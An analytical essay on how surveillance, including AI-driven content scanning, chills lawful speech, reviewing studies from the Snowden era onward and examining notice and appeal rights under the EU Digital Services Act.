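People who promote monitoring don't always distinguish deterring crime from deterring criticism. Penney and Schneier, in their July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, quote Larry Ellison, a founder of the technology company Oracle: "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting." "Best behavior" might mean not stealing or not complaining about the mayor.

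### Fear and conformity

Schauer thought people hold back because they fear punishment. Solove added vaguer worries, such as embarrassment or ending up on a list of suspicious people, and compared mass surveillance's effect on society to pollution.

Jon Penney, a Canadian law professor, theorizes that people who know they are being watched are often unsure what the watcher expects, so they do what everyone else seems to be doing. They become more conventional as well as quieter. He thinks the fear of punishment explains too little about self-censorship. His book *Chilling Effects* (2025) names four things that strengthen the effect: surveillance itself, messages aimed at a particular person, uncertainty about the rules, and the authority of whoever is watching.

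If people censor themselves because they fear punishment, monitoring should silence them more as the penalties grow, and hardly at all where there are none. If they censor themselves to conform, monitoring should silence people with unpopular opinions even where nobody gets punished, and people who agree with the majority might speak up more. Clearer rules and milder penalties would reduce the fear but might not reduce the conformity.

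### A model of speaking out

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, turned the fear explanation into mathematics. Each person in their model wants to express a certain amount of dissent, from 0 to 1, and decides how much of it to express. An authority controls three things. *Tolerance* is the most dissent it will leave alone. *Severity* is how hard it punishes anything above that level. *Surveillance*, v, determines how likely it is to notice someone. Because louder dissent is easier to notice, a person who expresses an amount a has this chance of being seen:

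chance = v + (1 − v) × a

People also differ in boldness, which is how much they value speaking their minds compared with avoiding punishment.

Suppose tolerance is 0.2 and every offence brings a punishment of severity 1. A man with a boldness of 2 wants to express 0.6. If he limits himself to the permitted 0.2, he holds back 0.4, a loss to him of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If surveillance is 0.2 and he says everything, the authority has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 chance of seeing him, so his expected punishment is 0.68. That is less than 0.8, so he speaks freely. If surveillance rises to 0.6 while the rules and the penalty stay the same, his expected punishment becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and he cuts back to 0.2.

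A woman who is just as bold but wants to express 0.9 still does so, because keeping within the limit would mean a loss of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, while her expected punishment is only 0.96. So when every offence carries the same penalty, extra monitoring silences moderate critics but not the angriest ones, which might make the opposition look more extreme than it is.

The pattern changes if the penalty grows with the offence. Suppose the punishment is 3 times the amount by which someone exceeds the limit. With surveillance at 0.2, the man and the woman would both cut back to about 0.39, since going a little over the limit is worth the risk but going far over it isn't. With surveillance at 0.6, they would both cut back to 0.2. Someone who wanted to express only 0.3 would express all of it with surveillance at 0.2.

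In the model, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, monitoring everything and threatening a punishment harsh enough to deter even the boldest person. If people believe the threat, the authority never has to carry it out. This fairly describes what the Party in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would like to achieve, although it punishes many people in pursuing it.

Daymude and his co-authors also simulated an authority that starts out moderate and learns by trial and error, changing one setting slightly at a time and keeping the change if it lowers the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing nearly everyone would have been too great a burden. By about round 250 it allowed all dissent. Then it tightened the limit bit by bit, and people dissented a little less each time. By round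 5,000 hardly any dissent remained. Daymude and colleagues compare this to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, when the Chinese leadership invited criticism and then sent thousands of the critics to labour camps.

Each round in the model represents days to weeks, so 5,000 rounds would take at least 13 years, long enough for elections, wars or a change of leader to interrupt the process. In simulations with bolder people who wanted a moderate amount of dissent, the authority almost never became repressive and ended up tolerating nearly everything. Refusing to give in early therefore has a large effect on the outcome in the model.

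The model leaves out two things that matter for content scanning. Its authority never punishes anyone by mistake, whereas scanners do. People in the model also worry only about punishment, so surveillance has no effect when the severity of punishment is zero, and the conformity Penney describes can't occur.

### What people looked up after Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from large internet companies. The monitoring had gone on for years, but the public learned about it over a few days, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the news.

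Penney (2016) studied views of 48 English Wikipedia articles matching terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security watches for on social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". People opened these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent after June 2013.

Because traffic may have been changing anyway, Penney also fitted one trend line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after. The gap between the lines was 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May 2013. Some of that gap came from the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the drop was 24 per cent.

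But views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by 15 per cent in the same month, so Penney compared the 30 terrorism articles that seemed most sensitive with articles on less worrying subjects. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for articles about security agencies and 2 per cent for articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines. When he corrected for the way one month's traffic tends to resemble the last, the fall for security agencies shrank to 7 per cent, while the figure for terrorism barely changed. Depending on the comparison, the revelations could account for a drop of 7 to 24 percentage points.

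The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have sent people to these articles shortly before Snowden's leaks, in which case views would probably have fallen in June even without the leaks. Penney's trend line uses all the months since January 2012, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. He also counted page views rather than people, and readers of English Wikipedia live all over the world.

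Nobody had gone to prison for reading an encyclopaedia, and Penney doubted that fear of prosecution could fully explain the drop. That makes his study a rather poor fit for the model Daymude and his co-authors use it to illustrate. Penney preferred Solove's idea of a general atmosphere of caution. To check that the topics were sensitive, he had asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid those topics if the government were monitoring people online. He reads the answers as support for his view, but they averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), on the unlikely side of the middle.

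In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), the privacy campaigner Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker compared the popularity of 282 Google search terms in eleven countries before and after the leaks. They asked people to rate how sensitive each term was, and found that searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, describes the change as small but definite and notes that it appeared only in the United States. The post also calls it a wild exaggeration to say, as one headline did, that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

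Google Trends, the tool they used, measures how popular a search is relative to others, not how many people made it. If the leaks set off a surge of searches about the NSA, the share of other searches would fall even if people made just as many of them, and a five per cent fall is small enough for this to matter.

### What people say they would do

Researchers who want to know why people hold back have to ask them or run an experiment. In 2016 Elizabeth Stoycheff, who teaches journalism at Wayne State University, showed people a made-up Facebook post about American airstrikes on Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it. Some participants first saw a reminder that the government monitors what people do online. The university's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* explains that she was testing the "spiral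 of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them.

Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* describes a study of 255 participants, most of whom supported or tolerated surveillance. Under government surveillance, these participants spoke up more when they thought they were in the majority and less when they thought they were in the minority. Participants who rejected surveillance did not show this pattern.

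This result is consistent with Penney's idea of conformity, whereas fear of punishment can't easily explain why anyone would speak *more*. It is also a problem for the "nothing to hide" argument, because the people who accepted surveillance were the ones it influenced. But participants only said what they would do and didn't actually post anything. The sample was also small, and splitting 255 people by their attitude to surveillance and by whether they felt outnumbered leaves few in each group.

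People also conform when no government is watching. In 2013, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,801 American adults about Snowden's revelations. It found that 86 per cent were willing to discuss them in person, but 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them on those platforms. People were also more willing to speak if they thought their audience agreed with them. Some of the silence that people blame on monitoring may therefore come from the prospect of arguing with friends or relatives.

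*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) compared government monitoring with monitoring by companies. In March 2014, Penney asked 1,212 American internet users how they would respond to several hypothetical situations.

| Situation | Less likely to write about certain topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|---|
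| They receive a legal threat over something they posted | 75% | 81% | 59% |
| The government monitors online activity | 62% | 78% | 78% |
| A friend receives a legal warning | Not reported | 76% | 77% |
| A vague law bans online harassment | 39% | 69% | Answers almost evenly spread |
| An internet company monitors online activity | Not reported | 61% | 65% |

The threat addressed to respondents personally had the largest effect on what they would write, as Penney's theory predicts. It also worked on people who thought it was wrong. Only 34 per cent said they would challenge a mistaken notice, and most of the rest cited the cost. The result for the friend's warning suggests that one police report or closed account can influence people who merely hear about it. Younger people were slightly more likely to say they would hold back.

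These percentages probably overstate self-censorship. Respondents answered nine months after the Snowden leaks, when surveillance was in the news, and saying that one would be "more careful" takes no effort. Being more careful can also mean checking a fact or leaving out an insult, and "certain topics" might include illegal ones.

### Hong Kong and East Germany

On 30 June 2020 China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that punishes offences such as secession and subversion with up to life in prison. In *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), Mona Wang and Jonathan Mayer examined a sample of tweets from 2019 and found that users who gave their location as Hong Kong were 33 per cent more likely than the average user to have since hidden their accounts from the public. These users had also deleted more tweets. They were not much more likely to have closed their accounts, so they seem to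 have stayed online and become more discreet. Their missing tweets were more often politically sensitive than those missing elsewhere.

This is better evidence of self-censorship than a survey, because these people actually deleted tweets. But the law's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Hong Kong's police had been arresting protesters since 2019, and people may have deleted old posts before emigrating or applying for a job. Users in Taipei, whom the Hong Kong police can't arrest at home, deleted tweets at similar rates. *Self-Censorship Under Law* suggests that they were worried about travelling to China, since the law claims to cover speech abroad. That may be right, but something else happening across the region could also explain the deletions in both cities.

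East Germany shows how long the damage from surveillance can last. The Stasi's informers were neighbours and colleagues, and some districts had far more of them than others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares otherwise similar places on either side of district borders. After reunification, people in places where there had been more informers trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

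Comparing districts across borders gives better evidence of cause and effect than a simple correlation, but it assumes that the districts didn't differ in other ways that mattered. The study measured trust and income rather than speech. Its results may also depend on the informers having been human. Someone who finds out that software flagged her email may become warier of email, but she has no new reason to distrust her friends, as she would if one of them had reported on her.

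### Is a machine easier to ignore?

Experiments comparing human and machine watchers appear to conflict, but two found that people were more at ease with machines. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk about their health to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of opening up, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found in 2021 that people were more willing to let an employer track their behaviour if only technology handled the data, because they expected less judgement.

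Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek got the opposite result in 2024. In their four experiments, people felt they had less autonomy when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did, and they complained more. In a brainstorming task, those monitored by the algorithm came up with fewer ideas. Participants objected less when the researchers presented the monitoring as a way to help them improve rather than to evaluate them.

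The results probably differ because people relax when they don't expect the computer to judge them and dislike it when they do. This supports Stanley's view that people fear the consequences of being overheard. It doesn't help Posner's argument that a machine's reading is harmless, since scanners are built to judge. But none of these experiments measured political speech, so they are only a rough guide to what people would write under an AI censor.

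Research on people who live with automated monitoring consists mostly of surveys. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, 58 per cent of pupils whose schools monitor them agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts online because of the monitoring, and 80 per cent said they were more careful about what they searched for. Avoiding some of those searches would have done no harm, but a pupil who avoids looking up "self-harm" may miss out on help.

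CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of campaign groups and charities, says in its 2026 report on AI that members of such groups feel watched and are more afraid to take part in public life. Fifty-six per cent of its survey respondents were concerned about AI surveillance online. Jalal Abukhater, of the Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh, told CIVICUS that people in Gaza are terrified of using WhatsApp because they think Israeli AI systems could mark their families as targets. But people can be concerned without censoring themselves, and the survey respondents work for organisations that campaign on the subject. Similarly, the claim that visa holders in the United States have deleted posts comes from the unions suing over the monitoring.

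AI companies could measure the effect on chatbot users more easily than anyone else. News of OpenAI's police referrals spread in August 2025 and again after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026. OpenAI could check whether users then asked fewer questions about violence, suicide or crime, using a tool like Anthropic's Clio to avoid having anyone read individual chats. A drop wouldn't prove that innocent people had held back, but so few users are dangerous that nearly all of a large drop would have to come from harmless ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a comparison.

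### Do the effects last?

Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports Penney's remark that the dip in Google searches was brief, with searches returning to normal after a few months. His Wikipedia data seem to show a longer effect. Views of the terrorism articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards. But this reversal appears only if the article on Hamas is left out. Leaving it out was reasonable because a war had distorted its traffic, but a claim about a lasting chill shouldn't depend so heavily on one article.

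People may have relaxed because nothing happened to them. If so, the fading of the chilling effect supports the fear explanation, and the effect would be less likely to fade where people keep seeing others punished. A WeChat user whose messages vanish every week, or a pupil whose classmates get called to the office, gets regular reminders of monitoring. The NSA never gave such reminders to people reading about dirty bombs.

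Sceptics also point out that people say one thing about privacy and do another. In Germany, distrust of how the state and companies handle data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, yet only a minority of internet users said they had changed how they managed their own data. The same pattern seems to appear here, as 62 per cent of Penney's respondents said they would write less, while Google searches fell by 5 per cent. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of people and the other a change in searches. Still, what people did is much better evidence of the size of the effect than what they said. The surveys are more useful for comparing different kinds of watcher, since the same people answered about each.

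A harder objection is that the Snowden studies measured the effect of news about surveillance rather than of surveillance itself. The NSA was collecting data before and after June 2013, and only the news changed. This is partly unavoidable, since people can't censor themselves in response to a programme they don't know about, but the news may also have changed what interested them. Penney's comparison with other security articles partly answers this objection. If the leaks had just drawn readers to other subjects, those articles should have lost about as many readers as the ones on terrorism. After his correction, they lost far fewer.

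If, as this objection implies, people censor themselves because they know about monitoring, a company that tells its users plainly about scanning and police referrals may silence more of them than one that hides both in its terms of service. Secrecy is still worse, since people can't object to what they don't know about, but reformers who support openness rarely mention this drawback.

Some studies have found no chilling effect. Penney cites an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which the risk that embarrassing behaviour would appear online didn't make people behave more conventionally or change how they valued their privacy. Roberts found that Chinese bloggers didn't avoid a subject after a censor deleted their post about it. These results count against the idea that any monitoring makes everybody more timid. We can't infer much from them about monitoring that can lead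 to an arrest, because the experiment's participants risked only embarrassment and most of the bloggers had lost only a post.

Before most of this research existed, Solove admitted that concrete evidence of deterrence was hard to find. There is now reasonably good evidence that surveillance can make people avoid lawful subjects. Outside countries that imprison critics, however, there is only weak evidence that it affects most people this way or that the effect lasts long.

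### When moderation helps people speak

Threats and abuse also silence people, so monitoring that removes such messages could increase the amount of speech. Penney's survey gave this some support. It found that 47 per cent of respondents thought a law against cyberbullying would have no effect on what they wrote, although critics say such laws chill speech. The results also suggested that the law might make women more willing to share things online, but the difference between men and women was small. Both findings are about a hypothetical law.

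Field experiments are more convincing. In one, Rafael Jiménez-Durán reported randomly chosen hateful posts to Twitter, which made the company more likely to remove them. The people attacked in the posts then became more active, while the users who wrote the posts neither posted less nor became less likely to post hate again.

J. Nathan Matias tested a milder measure on a large Reddit science forum. He posted a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions, stating the rules and saying that moderators enforced them. Newcomers in those discussions broke fewer rules, and about 70 per cent more of them took part. Telling newcomers that moderators were watching therefore increased participation, probably because the notice also explained what to expect.

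Both experiments took place on public forums, where writers expect strangers to read their posts and moderators can protect people by removing abuse aimed at them. Scanning a private chat between two friends seldom protects either of them in this way, though it might if one is a child and the other a groomer. The results also depend on what the moderators remove. The services that flagged replies to racists as racist insults would silence some of the people moderation is supposed to protect.

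### Would AI monitoring stop social progress?

In their July 2026 essay, Penney and Schneier argue that the greatest danger of AI surveillance is its effect on how societies change. They expect systems that track everything people do in public and much of what they do in private, and immediately punish any offence, from shoplifting to littering. Fear and conformity would spread, people would stop experimenting with forbidden ways of living, and social progress would become "impossible".

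Penney and Schneier's claim about technology is mostly plausible. Language models are already cheap enough to use for reading a whole country's messages, and China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras. The essay describes how the authorities in Beijing recognised a debtor, Lao Duan, at a crossroads and put his face, name and identity number on a billboard that called him untrustworthy. But a government would have to choose to enforce every petty rule, and many voters would hate it. Penney and Schneier accept that this is a choice, since they end by calling for bans and privacy laws.

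They also claim that the four mechanisms in Penney's book produce a far greater chill when combined. The survey offers some support, because a personal legal threat worried people more than general monitoring did. But nobody has tested the combination on a whole society, and instant enforcement would weaken one of the mechanisms, uncertainty. If a camera fines a driver the moment she exceeds the speed limit, she knows exactly how fast she may go and has no reason to drive well below the limit. Uncertainty would remain high only if the rules were vague, like China's ban on content that "disrupts social order".

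Penney and Schneier's most interesting claim is historical. They say that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana went from immoral and illegal, to moral but illegal, to moral and legal, because some people broke the law and showed everyone else that the law was wrong. This is an argument that societies benefit when the police fail to catch everyone. Much of that behaviour was a crime at the time, so deterring it would have been successful law enforcement rather than a chilling effect in Schauer's sense.

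The history of gay rights in England supports them up to a point. In 1954 a court sent the journalist Peter Wildeblood to prison for homosexual offences, partly on the evidence of letters he had written to an airman. After his release he wrote a book about it and testified to the Wolfenden committee, which recommended in 1957 that private sex between men should be legal. Parliament agreed ten years later. Software that scanned every letter would have caught many more men like Wildeblood, and most would have lost their jobs and reputations. But Wildeblood had already been caught when he helped to persuade the committee, and he did so by lawful means.

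Perfect enforcement can also lead to the repeal of a bad law. In his first inaugural address, in 1869, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed than to enforce them strictly. If every marijuana smoker in the United States had been fined each time, the laws might have been repealed sooner, because tens of millions of voters would have been furious. Strict enforcement wouldn't have helped gay men in the 1950s, who were few and widely disliked. Penney and Schneier's argument is therefore much stronger for small, unpopular minorities, who are also the people most silenced by conformity, than for popular vices.

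Even in these cases, it is too strong to say that AI monitoring makes progress impossible. Daymude's simulations suggest that an authority may give up on repression if enough people defy it early, and real governments also face elections, courts and foreign pressure. A more reasonable claim is that AI monitoring could slow some kinds of progress and make them harder for the people who start them.

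### From governments to companies

Most of this research concerns governments, but companies do most of the scanning described so far. Penney's survey compares the two most directly. In it, 78 per cent of respondents said they would be more careful about what they said if the government were monitoring them, and 61 per cent if an internet company were. He suggests that people expect a company to look after narrow commercial interests, whereas a government can punish them for almost anything. The gap might be smaller today, because Americans have since learned how often companies pass information to the police.

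PRISM collected data from companies, and people who avoided Google searches after reading about it in 2013 were worried about what Google might hand over. The results on searches and Wikipedia therefore probably also apply to companies that report users to the police, such as OpenAI. The effect is probably weaker, because OpenAI reports very few people, while the NSA seemed to be collecting everything.

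The results from Hong Kong and East Germany apply least to monitoring by companies. A platform can delete a post or close an account, but it can't imprison anyone for life, and it doesn't recruit its customers' friends as informers. An employer's power is closer to a government's, because it can take away someone's income. An employee who stops criticising a new policy on Slack is behaving rationally, and fear of punishment explains the silence well enough without a theory of conformity.

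What the company looks for probably affects self-censorship as much as whether the monitor is a company or a government. If the company only compares pictures with fingerprints of known CSAM, hardly anybody has a reason to hold back lawful speech. If it uses a classifier to find new images, a father has a reason to hesitate before photographing his son for the doctor. If it uses a language model to look for people who seem "fixated on violence", a novelist, a historian and a frightened teenager have to guess how their questions will look to a stranger.

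## Notice and appeal for people who are flagged

The seventh condition of the Orwellian charge, no recourse, is met if people can't learn that a system has flagged them or can't contest the flag. For example, a novelist may misjudge how his questions will look to a chatbot company and never learn that he was flagged.

### Three kinds of notice

*Notice of monitoring* is a public statement that monitoring takes place, such as OpenAI's blog post about police referrals. *Notice of the rules* is a public explanation of what the monitors are looking for. *Notice of a decision* is a message to one person that somebody has acted against her, and why. Winston Smith has notice of monitoring, since everyone knows about the telescreens, but the Party doesn't give him notice of the rules or of its decisions about him.

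There can be a good reason to withhold notice of a decision, because a man who learns that a company has reported him for grooming can wipe his phone before the police arrive. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, allows for this. A company that hands over a user's data under an official order must tell the user, but the text published by the Council of the EU lets the authority that issued the order decide when, and sets no deadline.

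The need for secrecy usually ends with the investigation. Under American wiretap law, the people named in an order normally receive notice within 90 days after the order ends, although a judge can postpone it. American law has no similar notice requirement for users whom a company voluntarily reports to the police.

Telling people that they are monitored can make them censor themselves, but telling them about decisions can partly counter this. If a company always tells people when it acts against them, those who have heard nothing know that it has taken no action. If it sometimes doesn't tell them, they can't be sure, like Winston in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Posting the rules can also encourage people to speak. Newcomers to Reddit's science forum who saw the rules above a discussion were more likely to join in.

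None of this covers flags that a reviewer dismisses. The DSA requires an explanation only when a company restricts something, so a novelist whose chat a stranger has read and cleared hears nothing. But notifying people about dismissed flags might be worse. In the Microsoft example, it would mean sending 9.6 million notices telling innocent people that someone had checked their photos for child abuse. For dismissed flags, publishing a total is probably better than notifying each person.

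### What happens to a removed post in Europe

Suppose a woman in Lyon posts a doctored picture of a minister in handcuffs as a joke, and Facebook's software removes it as misinformation.

Article 17 of the DSA entitles her to a statement of reasons. Facebook must tell her what it did, which facts it relied on, whether it used software, which rule the picture broke and why, and how she can appeal. The law professor Martin Husovec notes in *Fair Moderation Process* (2024) that software may write the statement. Companies don't have to send one to people whose contact details they lack or who post deceptive commercial material in bulk. Someone who uses a network of bots to spread war propaganda is usually still entitled to a statement, because propaganda isn't commercial. Separate rules on notice apply when an authority orders a removal.

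Under Article 20, she then has at least six months to complain to Facebook for free. Facebook may not leave the decision on her complaint to software alone, and qualified staff must supervise it.

If Facebook rejects her complaint, or even if she never made one, Article 21 lets her go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, is free for users. According to its May 2026 *Transparency Report*, it asks the platform for the post and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. A decision takes 65 days on average, and the platform doesn't have to follow it.

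People who are flagged can also sue. In October 2023 X hid the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, from search suggestions after he shared an article criticising the EU's plan to scan private messages for child abuse. X didn't tell him, and he found out because other people could no longer find him. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the Digital Services Act by failing to explain the restriction properly.

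These steps mostly test whether a platform applied its rules correctly, not whether the rules are good. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms took 99 per cent of their decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms rather than because someone had reported illegal content. If a platform's terms banned jokes about ministers, the woman in Lyon might well lose her complaint. A court could still help her, because Article 14 requires platforms to consider users' freedom of expression when they enforce their terms.

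### How often users win

Platforms must also send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had labelled 43 per cent of the decisions fully automated. Much of this moderation has little to do with speech, since two of the three most common grounds were unsafe or prohibited products and breaches of the rules on consumer information.

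*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles what the largest platforms reported about complaints in the second half of 2025. The table lists its totals alongside those from the European Commission and Appeals Centre Europe.

| Type of appeal | Period | Appeals decided | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to platforms | First two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaints to the largest platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
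| Disputes before all independent bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | October 2025 to September 2026 | Not stated | 74% |

The 85 per cent figure probably reflects platforms' failure to respond more than bad decisions. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe decided 72 per cent of its cases in the user's favour because the platform had sent it nothing to review. Users won 88 per cent of cases when these defaults are included, but only 59 per cent of those in which the centre saw the content.

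Even the 59 per cent doesn't mean that platforms remove too much, because most of the cases came from people who wanted someone else's post taken down, and they account for roughly four in five of the wins. Among people who wanted their own post back, 52 per cent won, in fewer than 600 cases. The 52 per cent is the relevant figure for censorship, but it comes from a small group who were motivated enough to appeal twice.

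People who lose a whole account do worst. More than 5,000 of them brought eligible disputes, but the centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 150. According to its next report, *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content in a year and received two of those it needed. A default win does little for someone whose account stays closed, and the centre often can't find out whether platforms carry out its decisions.

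### How good is the public database?

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 with 630 million statements the platforms filed in a database. The two sources should agree on how often each platform acted on its own initiative to enforce its terms. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions against users' content, but the database contained about 170,000. X reported 21 million but had filed no statements about them.

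The automation labels are also unreliable. X labelled nearly all its filed decisions as manual, although it had supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs as fully automated, but described extensive automation in their reports. TikTok labelled 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. The overall figure of 43 per cent therefore depends heavily on how each company labels its decisions.

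*A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) audited the database's first year and found TikTok records that dated the moderation earlier than the post. The database still has problems. Inconsistencies and data quality were on the agenda when the Commission met the largest platforms on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

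The reasons platforms give can lack detail. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements from 25 platforms, using a language model to code them and checking its work. Eighteen had no written explanation of why the item broke the rule. The sample is tiny, and users may receive fuller explanations than the public sees. But if a statement names a rule without connecting it to the post, the woman in Lyon has no reasoning to dispute in an appeal.

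### Appeals over private messages

Husovec points out that some messaging apps fall outside the DSA's rules on explanations and appeals, because they only transmit what users send. The EU's temporary exception for scanning private messages fills part of this gap by requiring companies that rely on it to offer a complaints procedure. The European Commission published the results:

| Company | Complaints, 2023 | Reversed, 2023 | Complaints, 2024 | Reversed, 2024 |
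|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (items) | 254,500 | 11,600 (4.6%) | 76,900 | 1,800 (2.3%) |
| Google (accounts) | 297 | 10 (3.4%) | 216 | 19 (8.8%) |
| Yubo (accounts) | 1,159 | About 50 (4.3%) | 31 | 0 |

LinkedIn received one complaint in the two years and Microsoft none. These rates are far below the 39 per cent for the largest platforms' decisions in general. One explanation is that companies seldom make mistakes about CSAM, which is plausible where they match files against known images. Another is that many guilty people presumably appeal, hoping to get their accounts back.

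But a low reversal rate can also come from a poor appeals process. Suppose a company removes 100,000 items, 200 of them by mistake. Half the people it wrongly accused appeal, as do 5 per cent of the others, and reviewers correct every mistake that reaches them. They reverse 100 decisions out of 5,090, or about 2 per cent. If the company instead made 1,000 mistakes and people appealed at the same rates, but reviewers recognised only one in five of the mistakes that reached them, they would reverse 100 decisions out of 5,450, also about 2 per cent.

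Either company could report a figure like Meta's 2.3 per cent. Statistics like these would make Google's refusal to restore the account of Mark, the father in San Francisco, look correct. To tell the two companies apart, an independent reviewer would have to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those nobody appealed.

High reversal rates are just as hard to interpret. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent of the decisions that people complained about, perhaps because sellers corrected their listings and asked SHEIN to restore them.

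No company reported that a user had complained to a court, although only Google and Yubo gave separate information on this. Innocent users who were flagged may have been satisfied with the internal procedure, or they may have decided that an account wasn't worth a lawsuit that would link their name to child abuse. They also have few other options, since Appeals Centre Europe doesn't take CSAM cases.

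### An AI company, an immigration agency and a Chinese platform

OpenAI and Anthropic let people appeal through an online form when they close an account. European law may not add much to that. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, which brings extra duties such as independent audits. But the EU act's appeal rules, in Articles 20 and 21, apply to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a private chat isn't public. A banned user in the EU may be entitled to a statement of reasons if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service, but probably not to an independent appeal.

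If the company has reported a user to the police, the user may first learn of it when an officer comes to the door. The DSA requires hosting services to report suspected serious crimes, and Husovec observes that the police can learn a person's identity this way without first getting the order that some countries require. The person can contest what the police or a court then does, but has no procedure for contesting the report.

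People's rights under American immigration law depend heavily on where they are, and someone applying for a visa abroad has almost none. Officers don't have to give a reason when they refuse a person on security grounds, which include endorsing terrorism, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) that judges generally can't review a consular officer's refusal. If software misreads an applicant's posts, the applicant may therefore never learn which ones.

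A foreigner facing deportation from inside the country receives a written list of charges and a hearing before an immigration judge, and can eventually appeal to a federal court. These protections are much stronger than a chatbot user's, though the foreigner may be detained while waiting. The charges state the legal ground for deportation but needn't include how officials found the person. The public learned about the "Tiger Team" only because two academic associations sued.

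Since 2022, China has required services that use recommendation algorithms to offer users a convenient way to appeal and to tell them the result. But the WeChat user whose joke about Xi Jinping never arrived got no notice of a decision he could appeal. Even if he had complained, the content rules are so vague that he could hardly have shown his joke was allowed. A user whose account WeChat closes at least knows about it, but she has no independent court to turn to if the reason is political.

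### People who never appeal

Critics say appeals help only people who know their rights and don't give up easily, and the figures support this. TikTok reported taking 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025 and receiving about 15 million complaints, or one for every 17 actions. Users took about one dispute to an independent body for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. In Penney's survey, only about a third of people said they would challenge a legal notice even if it was mistaken.

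Platforms can also make appealing pointless or unpleasant. *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes the Commission's provisional view that Facebook and Instagram don't let people explain their side or attach evidence when they appeal. The woman in Lyon couldn't say that she was joking. The DSA also allows platforms to temporarily stop handling complaints from people who keep making plainly baseless ones. YouTube did so 1.5 million times in six months, and outsiders can't easily check how many of those complaints were baseless.

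Still, one person who persists with an appeal and wins can help many others if the platform restores every copy of the post and rechecks similar decisions. Organisations can also pursue appeals on other people's behalf, and Appeals Centre Europe credits user groups with making March 2026 its busiest month up to then. Demand is growing quickly, with 43,000 disputes reaching the centre in the year to September 2026. The right to appeal can be worth having even if only one person in seventeen uses it, but it can't be the main protection for the rest.

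### Reviewers who trust the machine

A human reviewer is little use if she accepts whatever label the software gives. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. A moderator with a long queue and a daily target has a strong incentive to avoid extra effort.

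Other research is more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs. Content moderators fall between these two groups, since they know the rules well but work fast and rarely meet the people their decisions affect.

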